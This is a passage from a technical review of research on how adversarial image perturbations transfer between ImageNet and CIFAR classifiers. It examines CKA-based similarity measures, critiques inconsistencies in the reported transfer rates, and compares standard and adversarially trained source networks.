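| MNASNet-0.5 | 2.2 | 67.7 | 87.5 | 78.4 |
| ResNet-18 | 11.7 | 69.8 | 89.1 | 79.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 25.6 | 76.1 | 92.9 | 83.3 |
| ResNet-101 | 44.5 | 77.4 | 93.5 | 85.9 |
| ResNet-152 | 60.2 | 78.3 | 94.0 | 86.7 |
| DenseNet-121 | 8.0 | 74.4 | 92.0 | 82.7 |
| DenseNet-169 | 14.1 | 75.6 | 92.8 | 85.0 |
| DenseNet-201 | 20.0 | 76.9 | 93.4 | 85.2 |
| RegNet_X_400MF | 5.5 | 72.8 | 91.0 | 80.2 |
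| RegNet_X_800MF | 7.3 | 75.2 | 92.3 | 80.7 |
| RegNet_X_1.6GF | 9.2 | 77.0 | 93.4 | 83.3 |
| RegNet_X_32GF | 107.8 | 80.6 | 95.2 | 87.3 |

The attacks come from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source library. Klause and Bunzel ran five attacks in both untargeted and targeted form and four in only one form, which makes 14 settings. Besides PGD, FGSM and C&W, these include:

- **Auto Conjugate Gradient**, another iterated attack that uses gradients.
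- **DeepFool**, which looks for the nearest decision boundary and stops just past it.
- **Boundary Attack**, which starts from an image the network already gets wrong and moves it towards the original while the network still gets it wrong.
- **Square Attack**, which tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help.
- **Spatial Transformation**, which rotates and shifts the picture.

Klause and Bunzel did not report which images they attacked, how many there were, the perturbation budgets or the number of steps. Without these details, nobody can rerun the experiment exactly or compare its rates with those from other studies.

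### Centred kernel alignment

Klause and Bunzel measured similarity with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two layers arrange the same set of images. Pass n images through both networks, and let X and Y hold the activations of the two layers, with one row per image. The tables K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ then record how alike the layers' responses are to each pair of images. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) gives the formula as

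HSIC(K, L) = tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)²

CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L))

The matrix H = I − (1/n)11ᵀ subtracts the averages, and tr adds up the diagonal entries. HSIC, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, is large when the two tables vary together. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the centred tables, as *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains, and runs from 0 to 1. If the activations already average zero, it has a simpler form, which appears in *The Geometry of Updates* (2026):

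CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

Suppose a layer in network A has one unit, which outputs 1, 1, −1 and −1 for four images. A layer in network B has two units, one with the same outputs as A's and one that outputs 1, −1, 1 and −1. With A's outputs as X and B's as Y, XᵀY is (4, 0), ‖XᵀX‖ is 4, and ‖YᵀY‖ is √32, because YᵀY has two diagonal entries of 4 and zeros elsewhere. CKA is 16 / (4 × 5.66) = 0.71. The score is below 1, even though B's layer contains everything in A's, because B's layer also encodes a second distinction.

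*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) attributes CKA's popularity to its ability to match corresponding layers of networks trained from different random seeds, which several earlier measures could not do. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that the usual estimate of HSIC can bias CKA scores upward when there are few images. Klause and Bunzel did not specify their estimator or the number of images, so it is unclear how much of their scores comes from this bias.

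### Diagonal Box Similarity

The CKA scores between every layer of one network and every layer of another form a table S, with one row per layer of the first network and one column per layer of the second. The score for the pair of networks appears to be the mean of this table, so pairs of layers at different depths get most of the weight.

Klause and Bunzel therefore proposed Diagonal Box Similarity (DBS), which uses only the cells near the diagonal. It draws a line from one corner of the table to the opposite one with Bresenham's algorithm, which picks the cells closest to a straight line. It then places a box around each cell (iₖ, jₖ) on the line and averages the cells that fall inside at least one box:

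DBS = (1/|U|) · Σ |Sᵢⱼ|, summed over all (i, j) in U

U = all cells with |i − iₖ| ≤ r and |j − jₖ| ≤ r for some k

Here r is the box size. The published formula swaps the upper limits for rows and columns, so a direct implementation would cut off the wrong side of the table when the networks have different numbers of layers.

Klause and Bunzel tried 19 box sizes, from 1 to 300, and chose a size of 5 by looking at heatmaps. That size gave scores from 0.40 to 0.75, and families such as VGG and ResNet stood out. Plain CKA ranged only from 0.32 to 0.57, with a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.05.

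A fixed box size covers a larger share of the table for shallow networks than for deep ones. With r = 5, it covers about 78% of the table for two 20-layer networks, which makes DBS close to the plain average, and about 10% for two 200-layer networks. Some of the difference between two DBS scores may therefore come from depth alone.

CKA similarity was highest between SqueezeNet-1.1 and MNASNet-0.5 (0.57) and lowest between VGG-11-BN and DenseNet-201 (0.32). It fell as the difference in the number of layers grew, and it was low between the DenseNets and all other designs.

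Klause and Bunzel found the highest scores in the earliest layers and attributed this to shared basic features such as edges. The first "layer" in their tables is DataParallel, a PyTorch wrapper that spreads a batch of images over several processors. Its output is the whole network's output, so its high scores may reflect similar final predictions instead of similar early features.

### The reported transfer rates

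The table gives the mean success rate of transferred attacks in each setting, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Attack | Untargeted (%) | Targeted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 46 (19) | 75 (12) |
| FGSM | 64 (22) | 83 (7) |
| Auto Conjugate Gradient | 89 (6) | 89 (5) |
| C&W, fewest pixels changed (L0) | 92 (3) | 93 (3) |
| C&W, smallest distance (L2) | 93 (3) | 93 (3) |
| DeepFool | 92 (3) | – |
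| Spatial Transformation | 94 (3) | – |
| Square Attack | – | 94 (3) |
| Boundary Attack | – | 94 (3) |

RegNet_X_32GF had the highest rate as a target in all 14 settings, and AlexNet had the lowest in eight. As a source, AlexNet had the highest rate in eight settings, and RegNet_X_32GF had the lowest in eight. Klause and Bunzel concluded that attacks made on small or simple networks transfer best, and that large or complex networks are easiest to fool. Parameter count does not explain this pattern, since AlexNet has about as many parameters as ResNet-152 but its rate as a target is 16 points lower.

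Some of the reported rates are inconsistent. The 14 rates by attack and the 20 rates by target should summarise the same cells, but the first set averages 85% and the second 80%. The untargeted PGD rates in the text range from 75% on AlexNet to 92% on RegNet_X_32GF, so their average cannot be the 46% given in the table.

### What the success rate measures

The white-box results are also unusual. Klause and Bunzel reported that every attack had a mean success rate of about 87% on its own source network, with a standard deviation of 4 points. Iterated untargeted attacks on undefended networks normally succeed nearly 100% of the time, while Su and colleagues found that one-step targeted attacks succeed less than 3% of the time. Because the reported rate stays at 87% across all these methods, it may not depend on the attack at all.

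There are three possible meanings of "success" for transferred attacks.

If the reported figures are ordinary transfer rates, meaning the share of images that the target misclassifies, not counting clean errors, then C&W images, which stop just past the source's boundary, would fool other networks 92% to 93% of the time but their own source only 87% of the time. C&W was the weakest attack for transfer in Su and colleagues' tests. Targeted PGD would also transfer better than untargeted PGD, the opposite of what Liu and colleagues and Su and colleagues found. Counting only the images that fooled the source could raise a transfer rate above the white-box rate, but it would not explain why images this close to the boundary transfer so well.

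Even if these rates are the share of all images that the target misclassifies, including clean errors, the clean errors are too few to explain them. The 20 networks misclassify an average of 27.6% of clean images, so an attack would have to fool about 90% of the images the target classifies correctly to reach a rate of 93%. If clean errors explained the rates, AlexNet and SqueezeNet would also look like the easiest targets, but they have the lowest rates.

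If the reported rate is the share of images that the target still classifies correctly, a high rate means that the attack failed, and most of the results fit earlier studies. Under this reading, untargeted PGD does the most damage, targeted attacks transfer less well than untargeted ones, and C&W, DeepFool and the Boundary Attack have almost no effect. Images made on AlexNet hardly affect other networks, as Rozsa and colleagues found. VGG-11, which Klause and Bunzel called the worst source for targeted PGD and FGSM, becomes the best source for both. This is consistent with Su and colleagues' tests, in which VGG networks were strong sources.

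The ranking of targets also supports this reading. Across the 20 networks, the reported rate correlates with top-1 accuracy at 0.91, or at 0.87 when AlexNet and SqueezeNet are excluded. RegNet_X_32GF has the highest rate in every setting and is also the most accurate of the 20.

Surviving accuracy is the most likely reading of the transfer results, but the published numbers do not prove it. The rates of 92% to 94% are higher than the top-1 accuracy of every network in the set, so Klause and Bunzel would have had to select images that the networks already classified correctly, or count top-5 predictions. Even a top-5 count would need images slightly easier than the full validation set, because the networks' average top-5 accuracy is 90.5%, or 91.1% with torchvision's newer weights for the ResNets and RegNets. The white-box rate of 87% would also need a separate definition, because untargeted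 PGD cannot leave 87% of images correct on the network that supplies its gradients.

The finding about large networks depends on which reading is correct:

- **If the rate is the share of images that the target misclassifies, and clean errors do not count,** large and accurate networks are easier targets. The rate rises from 79% for ResNet-18 to 87% for ResNet-152, and from 80% to 87% across the RegNets.
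- **If clean errors do count,** large networks are easier targets by an even wider margin, because clean errors add more to the rates of weak networks.
- **If the rate is surviving accuracy,** large and accurate networks keep more correct answers under attack, partly because they had more to begin with.

A fairer comparison under the third reading would subtract the surviving accuracy from the clean accuracy. Assuming the counts use top-5 predictions, the VGGs lose the most (12.5 to 14.3 points), even though they have the most parameters. The RegNets lose 8.0 to 11.6 points, the ResNets 7.3 to 10.0, the DenseNets 7.8 to 9.2 and AlexNet 8.1. The VGGs were also the easiest targets in Wu and colleagues' matrix. Within the ResNet family, deeper networks lose less. These losses are rough estimates because the clean accuracy on the images Klause and Bunzel used is unknown, but they show no simple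 trend with size. The study is therefore not evidence that large networks are easier or harder to fool.

### Similarity scores against transfer rates

For each source and each setting, Klause and Bunzel compared the source's similarity to the other 19 networks with its transfer rates to them. They used four correlation measures and found some high correlations for AlexNet, the VGGs and the DenseNets, but none for the ResNets or RegNets. No attack showed a consistent relationship between similarity and transfer across sources. DBS did no better than CKA on average.

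The averages use absolute values of the correlations, which hides whether similarity goes with higher or lower transfer rates and also inflates them. With 19 points and no relationship, the average absolute Pearson correlation would still be about 0.19.

Differences between targets could produce the high values. CKA falls as the difference in depth grows, so the deepest targets are the least similar to a shallow source such as AlexNet. These targets also tend to have the highest reported rates from any source, so similarity to AlexNet will correlate negatively with the rate even if it has no effect on transfer. The correlation would be positive for very deep sources such as the DenseNets and weak for sources of medium depth. Subtracting each target's mean rate first, as in the worked example for four networks, would remove most of this problem.

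### The decision tree

Klause and Bunzel also trained a decision tree to predict the transfer rate of each pair from its similarity scores and the number of layers in each network. They used 80% of the data for training and 20% for testing. The table shows how much the tree reduced the mean squared error compared with always predicting the training average, and how many predictions came within 1 percentage point of the true rate.

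| Attacks in the group | Untargeted: error reduction (%) | Untargeted: within 1 point (%) | Targeted: error reduction (%) | Targeted: within 1 point (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | 95 | 74 | 99 | 96 |
| C&W | 94 | 71 | 98 | 91 |
| Single-step | −126 | 3 | 69 | 28 |
| PGD and FGSM | −19 | 1 | −6 | 4 |
| All white-box | −34 | 4 | −15 | 3 |
| All attacks | −25 | 4 | −2 | 8 |

A negative value means the tree did worse than the average. The abstract reports over 90% accuracy for black-box and C&W attacks, but only the targeted versions reached that level. Klause and Bunzel (2025) kept the claim in the abstract of the conference version, *Exploring the Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*.

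The mean squared error for these groups is close to zero, but that alone is weak evidence of accurate prediction. The rates have a standard deviation of about 3 points, so always predicting the average would give an error of about 0.0009 with rates on a scale from 0 to 1. If the rates follow a bell curve, about 26% of them would be within 1 point of the average.

The tree still did much better than the average. An error reduction of 94% to 99% leaves a typical error of only 0.3 to 0.7 points, which the narrow spread cannot explain. But there are two ways the tree could have achieved this without learning anything about similarity.

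The layer counts probably identify most of the 20 networks. If a target's rate is nearly the same for every source, the tree can use the target's layer count to look up its rate from the training data. Klause and Bunzel found that each source's rates for these attacks varied by no more than 10 points. If the rate is accuracy under attack and the attacks have almost no effect, each target's rate will be close to its clean accuracy whatever the source.

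Nearly identical examples probably also appeared in both the training and test data. The targeted black-box group contains two attacks, Square and Boundary, so each pair of networks has two rates with the same similarity scores and layer counts. In a random split, a test example's match is in the training data about 80% of the time, so the tree can often copy its rate. The targeted C&W group has the same overlap.

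The lack of any other inputs also helps to explain why the larger groups failed. The tree's inputs don't identify the attack, so they are identical for untargeted PGD, which averages 46%, and untargeted C&W, which averages 93%. But the tree also failed in one case where attacks weren't mixed. The single-step row covers only FGSM, the study's one single-step attack. There the tree cut the error by 69% for the targeted version but did far worse than the average for the untargeted one, whose rates vary much more between networks (a standard deviation of 22 points instead of 7).

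The most useful test would leave out every pair involving a particular network, train the tree on the rest, and predict the omitted transfer rates, because a designer with a new network would have no rates for it. A second test should remove the similarity scores and check whether the predictions get worse. Klause and Bunzel reported neither test.

Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, nevertheless built a security testing scheme on the results. Testers choose at least one source network very similar to their own and at least one very different from it, run attacks from both, and estimate the risk by regression. Cox and Bunzel suggest a CKA of at least 0.55 for similar sources and at most 0.35 for different ones. With a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.05, a normal distribution would put only about 4 of the 190 possible pairs above 0.55.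 They cite Klause and Bunzel as having demonstrated that CKA can estimate black-box success rates, but the correlations in that study do not support this. Testing several different sources is still sensible, even if CKA is a poor way to choose them.

### Attacks on pixels and attacks on internal layers

CKA compares the internal activations of two networks, but adversarial images change the pixels. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, showed why this difference matters. They considered a network f(x) = w · φ(x), where φ turns an image into a list of H internal features and w weights them. A second network uses transformed features and adjusted weights:

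φ̃(x) = Q⁻¹φ(x),  w̃ = Qᵀw

Here Q is any invertible matrix. The two changes cancel, so both networks give the same output for every image, and pixel attacks transfer perfectly between them.

Suppose the attacker adds a change δ directly to the internal features. The first network's output changes by w · δ and the second's by w · Qδ, which are generally different. If Q is a random rotation, the attack moves the second network's output in the intended direction only half the time. The average size of its effect on the second network is about √(2/(πH)) of its effect on the first, or 3.5% with H = 512 features.

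Gupta and colleagues tested the same idea by training 10 ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, changing only the random seed. They computed a single perturbation that pushed 20 images of one class towards a chosen class. Some perturbations changed the pixels, and others changed the activations of an internal layer. The pixel perturbations worked about as well, or slightly less well, on networks not used to make them. The internal ones mostly failed on other networks, although some made at the first layer transferred to some degree. Using up to seven networks to make the perturbation did not help.

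This experiment used one architecture and ten classes, so its transfer rates are weak evidence about ImageNet matrices. The mathematical argument is more relevant to CKA, because it shows that the score can be too high or too low to predict transfer. CKA does not change when the features rotate, so it would be 1 for two networks related by a rotation, even though internal attacks would not transfer between them. CKA does change when some features are stretched more than others. In the example with four images, suppose a copy of network B triples its second unit and divides the next layer's weight for that unit by three. The copy gives the same outputs as B, so all adversarial images transfer between them, but their CKA is only 0.78.

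CKA scores on clean images also do not measure how activations change when pixels change. Cox and Bunzel cite a 2018 analysis by Demontis and colleagues in which transfer depends on the size of the target's gradients, how well the two networks' gradients line up, and how much the loss used to make the attack varies. CKA measures none of these directly, and although networks with high CKA may still tend to have similar gradients, that needs a direct test.

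Gupta and colleagues also compared CKA with attack transfer between language models, using attacks on the models' internal inputs. These attacks transferred between fine-tuned versions of one model, which had CKA scores above 0.99. They almost always failed between independently trained models, although some of those pairs had scores as high as 0.99. The average cosine between the models' activations separated the two groups much better. It was above 0.9 for the fine-tuned versions and below 0.05 for the independent models. Their printed CKA formula has no centring step, which could have inflated the scores. Gupta and colleagues describe both measures as heuristics that may not be enough to capture transfer between a pair of models.

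## Thirty-six networks with and without adversarial training

None of the large matrices so far includes adversarially trained networks. Hwang and colleagues excluded them from their set of 69 and instead examined five adversarially trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10. In December 2025, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa published *Defense That Attacks*, in which they adversarially trained 36 ImageNet architectures. They then tested transfer from eight source networks, half adversarially trained, to sixteen targets.

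At a perturbation budget of 16/255, the adversarially trained sources fooled standard targets 6 percentage points more often than standard sources did, and adversarially trained targets 35 points more often. Other studies confirm the advantage against adversarially trained targets, but it is much smaller at 4/255. At that budget, standard sources do far better against standard targets.

### The networks and their training

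The 36 architectures are 29 convolutional networks and 7 vision transformers, ranging from MobileNetV3-Small with 2.6 million parameters to ViT-Large/16 with 304 million. The convolutional networks belong to the DenseNet, ResNet, EfficientNet, MobileNet and NASNet families. Awad and colleagues downloaded weights for the standard version of each architecture from TensorFlow's model zoo and trained the adversarial version themselves.

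Adversarial training with PGD is slow because each weight update requires several gradient computations. Awad and colleagues used a faster method, free adversarial training, which repeats each batch several times in a row and uses each gradient computation both to strengthen the perturbation and to update the weights. They set four passes per batch and a perturbation budget of 2/255.

The adversarially trained networks are only mildly robust. The DenseNet-121 among them classifies 63.5% of clean images correctly, but twenty steps of PGD cut its accuracy to 33.3% at a budget of 2/255 and to 8.1% at 5/255.

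Awad and colleagues measured transfer for 128 of the 5,112 ordered pairs in a full matrix of 72 networks. Their sources were four small networks, each with and without adversarial training: DenseNet-121, EfficientNet-B0, MobileNetV2 and ViT-Tiny/16. Their targets were both versions of eight larger networks: DenseNet-201, ResNet-152, ResNet-RS-152, EfficientNet-B7, EfficientNetV2-L, MobileNetV3-Large, NASNet-Large and ViT-Base/16. They used each source to attack the same 2,000 validation images, two per class, at a budget of 16/255, eight times the budget used in adversarial training.

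### How MIG differs from PGD

The attack for the transfer matrix was MIG, short for momentum integrated gradient. PGD takes the gradient at the current image. MIG takes it at 20 copies of the image, from very dark to full brightness, and combines the results into a score for each pixel value i:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · (1/s) · Σₖ ∂f(b + (k/s)(x − b))/∂xᵢ,  k = 1, …, s

Here b is a black image, s is 20, and f is the network's output. MIG divides the scores by the sum of their absolute values, adds them to a running total g, and moves the image:

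xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁))

The published algorithm adds the step, which is right if f is the loss. If f is the score of the correct class, the attack has to subtract the step.

Because b is black, xᵢ − bᵢ is never negative, so it does not change the direction in which a pixel moves. It also stays nearly constant for most pixels during the attack. MIG therefore behaves much like I-FGSM with momentum, run on a gradient averaged over 20 brightness levels. The averaging probably makes the perturbation depend less on details of the source model at one exact image.

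Awad and colleagues compared five networks and found that MIG images transferred between convolutional networks and transformers, while PGD images did not. They used PGD mainly to measure white-box robustness, so their transfer results depend on MIG alone.

### The results as transfer rates

Awad and colleagues reported the target's average accuracy after the attack, which the table converts to transfer rates. Each row averages 32 pairs. The rates count all 2,000 images, so they include the target's clean errors, which the fourth column shows separately. The last column gives the share of the target's correct answers that the attack made wrong, calculated from the average accuracies before and after the attack. The true share could be slightly higher because an attack sometimes corrects a mistake by accident.

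| Source → target | Remaining accuracy (%) | Transfer rate (%) | Clean errors (%) | Correct answers lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard → standard | 32.9 | 67.1 | 21.7 | 58 |
| Adversarially trained → standard | 26.6 | 73.4 | 21.7 | 66 |
| Standard → adversarially trained | 48.1 | 51.9 | 35.7 | 25 |
| Adversarially trained → adversarially trained | 13.2 | 86.8 | 35.7 | 80 |

Adversarial training protects a target well against attacks from standardly trained sources, which make it wrong on only a quarter of the images it otherwise classifies correctly. Most of the 51.9% transfer rate in that row comes from errors the target also makes on clean images. The protection disappears when the source is adversarially trained too.

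The next table separates convolutional networks (CNN) from transformers (ViT). It gives transfer rates in per cent for standard (Std) and adversarially trained (AT) sources, calculated from the published results for individual pairs. The gains are in percentage points.

| Source → target | Pairs per cell | Std targets: Std source | Std targets: AT source | Gain | AT targets: Std source | AT targets: AT source | Gain |
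|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN → CNN | 21 | 72.7 | 77.8 | +5.1 | 53.3 | 91.0 | +37.7 |
| CNN → ViT | 3 | 47.6 | 65.3 | +17.7 | 45.1 | 80.7 | +35.6 |
| ViT → CNN | 7 | 58.9 | 65.7 | +6.8 | 50.6 | 76.2 | +25.6 |
| ViT → ViT | 1 | 66.1 | 60.6 | −5.5 | 51.7 | 93.1 | +41.4 |

The adversarially trained source did better in all 32 pairs with adversarially trained targets and in 27 of 32 with standard targets. Three of the five exceptions pair networks from the same family: DenseNet-121 with DenseNet-201, EfficientNet-B0 with EfficientNet-B7, and ViT-Tiny with ViT-Base. An attacker who knows the target's family and that it had standard training therefore does better with a standard source from the same family.

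The advantage of adversarially trained sources mostly holds across architectures, but its size varies, although Awad and colleagues described it as independent of architecture. Architecture also affects transfer between adversarially trained networks. Adversarial images transfer 91% to 93% of the time between two such networks of the same type, and 76% to 81% between a convolutional network and a transformer. For ViT to ViT with both networks adversarially trained, this report uses the remaining accuracy of 6.90% from Awad and colleagues' table, although their text gives 11.95%.

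### The shared-features explanation

Awad and colleagues think that adversarial training makes different networks rely on the same visible parts of objects. They used integrated gradients to map which pixels mattered to the standard and adversarially trained versions of DenseNet-121. In a photograph of an ostrich, the adversarially trained version relied on the head, body and legs, while the standard version relied on feather texture and patches of background. If robust networks all rely on the same parts, a perturbation that disrupts how one network detects those parts should also disrupt the others.

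A few maps are not enough to show this, but Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) measured the similarity directly in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*. They altered photographs until a ResNet-50's next-to-last layer responded to them almost as it did to a different, chosen photograph, then checked whether other networks also responded alike to the two images. The average cosine between VGG-16's two responses was 0.33 when the ResNet-50 was standard, 0.53 when it was mildly robust, and 0.33 again when it had the strongest adversarial training. Mild adversarial training thus gave the ResNet-50 more of the features that standard networks share, and strong training removed the gain.

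Robust networks also resemble each other. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) tested two ResNets and two VGGs on CIFAR-10 and found that, after adversarial training, all four tended to be invariant to the same changes to an image. *Internal Representations of Vision Models Through the Lens of Frames* (2022) reports that similarity between architectures rises with the perturbation budget used in training.

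In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues marked each pixel value by whether the loss was sensitive to it and in which direction. The sensitive pixels for robust networks clustered on the objects in the photograph and overlapped across architectures, while those for standard networks were scattered and overlapped little.

*Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) confirms that networks' internal representations become more alike as robustness increases, but finds that their predictions disagree more, so the networks must diverge in some later part. This weakens the argument that shared features lead to shared mistakes, although networks that disagree on ordinary images could still respond to an attack in the same way.

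Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, attributed transfer to the source's smoothness, meaning how slowly its gradient changes as the image changes, and to how well its gradients align with the target's. They explained the success of mildly robust sources as a trade-off between smoothness and alignment. This explanation doesn't depend on the networks sharing concepts such as heads and legs, and Awad and colleagues' experiment cannot distinguish it from the explanation based on shared concepts.

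### Other possible causes

Adversarially trained targets make more mistakes on clean images, which raises their transfer rates. This cannot explain the advantage of adversarially trained sources, because both kinds of source attacked the same targets with the same images. But it does affect Awad and colleagues' claim that adversarially trained sources are even more effective against adversarially trained targets than against standard ones. They based this on the accuracy remaining after the attack, which was 13.2% for adversarially trained targets and 26.6% for standard ones. The two groups started at 64.3% and 78.3%, so each lost about 51 points. The claim holds only if the loss is measured as a share of the original accuracy, 80% against 66%.

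The convolutional block supplies 21 of the 32 pairs in each average, but giving the four blocks equal weight changes neither average gain by more than 0.3 points. With 2,000 images per cell, sampling error is about one point. The number of networks is a more serious limit, because all the results for transformer sources come from ViT-Tiny and all those for transformer targets come from ViT-Base. The loss of 5.5 points from ViT-Tiny to ViT-Base could be specific to that pair.

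Some of the transfer between adversarially trained networks may also come from their shared training recipe instead of the adversarial images. Awad and colleagues trained all their robust convolutional networks the same way, without data augmentation, whereas the standard networks they downloaded had been trained with their original developers' recipes. Hwang and colleagues found that changing the training regime alone cut transfer between two ResNet-50s from 69% to 26%. Training standard networks with the same recipe but without the adversarial perturbation would test whether the recipe contributes.

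The perturbations may also differ in actual size. All sources had the same limit of 16/255, but if robust networks have steadier gradients, as the smoothness explanation implies, the perturbations made with them will come closer to that limit. Awad and colleagues did not report how much their images were distorted or test random noise of the same size.

### Smaller budgets and stronger training

Two studies repeated the comparison at 4/255, the budget that RobustBench, a public ranking of robust networks, uses for ImageNet. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) used a standard and a robust WideResNet-101-2 as sources for most of its attacks, so that only the training differed. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2025) ran nine attacks on 68 standard and 17 robust ImageNet targets, with eight standard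 and three robust networks as sources.

The table shows how many points the success rate changed when a robust source replaced a standard one. For Fenaux and colleagues' results, it uses the robust source of median strength.

| Study | Attack budget | Change on standard targets | Change on robust targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awad and colleagues | 16/255 | +6 | +35 |
| Djilani and colleagues | 4/255 | −35 | +6 |
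| Fenaux and colleagues | 4/255 | −25 | +3 |

All three studies found that robust sources work better against robust targets, but the threat is much lower at the smaller perturbation budget. In Fenaux and colleagues' tests, robust targets misclassified 28.3% of clean images, 30.0% of adversarial images made with standard sources and 32.6% of those made with the median robust source. Their best attack with that source added 8 points to the clean error rate. When they modelled the attacker's and defender's choices as a game, telling the attacker whether the target was robust raised the target's expected error rate on ImageNet by at most 0.64 points. The warning from Awad and colleagues that widespread adversarial training could make networks in general more vulnerable therefore depends on attackers using large perturbations.

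On standard targets, the studies disagree about the direction of the effect. One likely reason is that a robust source resists small perturbations too well for an attacker to learn much from it. Wang and colleagues found that PGD at 4/255 fooled a robust ResNet-50 only 32.2% of the time, even with full access to its gradients. The resulting images fooled a standard ResNet-50 5.6% of the time. Images made on the standard model fooled the robust one 0.4% of the time, so sharing an architecture hardly helped when the training differed.

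At a perturbation budget of 16/255, PGD images made on a robust Swin-B, a transformer, fooled standard versions of ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B 68.0% and 71.4% of the time, while images made on a standard ResNet-50 fooled them 8.8% and 3.0% of the time. Wang and colleagues took the high rates as a sign that transfer rates at large budgets can reflect general damage to the image instead of a shared weakness. The size of the budget alone does not explain the gap, because the ResNet-50 images had the same limit. Swin-B and ResNet-50 also have different architectures, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of robust training.

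Wang and colleagues found a small shared weakness among robust networks at 4/255. PGD images transferred between four robust networks 5.8% of the time on average. Direct attacks fooled those networks only 14% to 42% of the time, and the transfer rate to each network was 12% to 23% of its direct rate. The average transfer rate from a standard ResNet-50 to three other standard networks was 2.8%.

Training strength is the other likely reason for the disagreement. Springer and colleagues ran targeted attacks at 16/255 using publicly released ResNet-50s as sources, each adversarially trained against perturbations of a different Euclidean length. With their best attack, success against VGG-16 rose from 40.0% for a standard source to 78.8% for a source trained at perturbation length 0.1, then fell to 62.4% at length 1. Against ViT, the same three sources gave 3.9%, 33.4% and 36.0%, so the best training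 strength depends on the target. When the targets were adversarially trained, success increased substantially with the robustness of the source.

The gain from mild training is smaller for untargeted attacks. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) reports a slight improvement that peaks at a training length of about 1/16. Awad and colleagues' 6-point gain on standard targets fits this pattern.

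Their four adversarially trained sources are also closer to the mild end of the range, keeping 7% to 14% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD at 4/255. The RobustBench networks in Djilani and colleagues' study keep 25% to 60% at the same budget against AutoAttack, a stronger test.

Fenaux and colleagues' results with the LGV attack are consistent with this. LGV continues to train the source at a high learning rate before attacking it. With the median robust source, it raised the error rate of standard targets by 31 points, while no other attack raised it by more than 11. Fenaux and colleagues suggested that the extra training makes the source less robust. No study in this group varied both the attack budget and the strength of training over a wide range, so their separate effects on untargeted transfer remain uncertain.

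### Training method and the row mean

The table gives each source's mean transfer rate in Awad and colleagues' matrix, calculated separately for the eight standard and eight adversarially trained targets. The architecture name alone does not identify a source.

| Source | Std targets: Std source (%) | Std targets: AT source (%) | AT targets: Std source (%) | AT targets: AT source (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
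| DenseNet-121 | 71.5 | 76.4 | 51.0 | 88.8 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 77.2 | 80.3 | 54.9 | 91.6 |
| MobileNetV2 | 60.0 | 71.9 | 50.9 | 88.7 |
| ViT-Tiny/16 | 59.8 | 65.1 | 50.8 | 78.3 |

Adversarially training MobileNetV2 raises its mean against standard targets by 12 points, while the best and worst of the four standard sources differ by 17 points. Against adversarially trained targets, the four standard sources are within about 4 points of each other, and adversarially training the source adds 27 to 38 points.

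The ranking also depends on which targets the set contains. Standard EfficientNet-B0 is slightly ahead of adversarially trained DenseNet-121 against standard targets, but 34 points behind it against adversarially trained ones. A single row mean over all sixteen targets hides this reversal and would change with a different mix of targets.

The two training methods affect transfer much as two architecture families do. Subtracting the row and column means from the four average rates leaves about +7 points where source and target had the same kind of training and −7 where they did not. This pattern is almost invisible in the column means, which are 70.3% for standard targets and 69.4% for adversarially trained ones, because adversarially trained targets resist standard sources but are vulnerable to adversarially trained ones and make more errors on clean images. A matrix that mixes training methods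 therefore needs separate row and column means for each method, just as related architectures need separate blocks.

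## Many modern targets attacked from a few sources

Hwang and colleagues' set of 69 networks includes only one ConvNeXt, and they tried to leave out networks pretrained on extra images. Two benchmark studies, from 2021 and 2023, include full matrices that cover more of the newer designs. Most studies from 2025 and 2026 attack many targets from one source or a few, which fills only some rows of a matrix. These studies suggest that plain vision transformers are hard targets, and that among networks with standard training, deeper members of a family are harder targets than shallower ones. However, the ranking of targets can change almost completely when the source changes.

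A search of preprints found no full matrix with more than 69 networks. Fenaux and colleagues tested 85 targets, but from only 11 sources.

### Forty-nine networks with one training recipe

In *RobustART*, Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021) trained 49 networks from 15 families: 37 convolutional networks, 10 transformers and 2 MLP-Mixers. They trained them all for 100 epochs with the same image augmentation. This comes close to isolating the effect of architecture, which was not possible with Hwang and colleagues' data.

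The main heatmap covers all 2,352 ordered pairs under FGSM at a budget of 8/255. Tang and colleagues call the results in two more heatmaps, at budgets of 2/255 and 0.5/255, almost the same. They presumably mean the pattern of high and low cells, since a perturbation 16 times smaller should fool far fewer networks. They measure robustness as the share of a network's correct answers that survive an attack. If the heatmaps follow the same rule, a weak network's errors on clean images do not raise the values in its column.

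Most of the networks fell into three groups. In most cases, images made on one group fooled members of that group more often than they fooled the others:

- **Common convolutional networks:** ResNet, ResNeXt, WideResNet, DenseNet, RegNetX and RepVGG.
- **Lightweight convolutional networks:** MobileNetV2, MobileNetV3 and ShuffleNetV2.
- **Networks without convolutional stages:** ViT, DeiT and MLP-Mixer.

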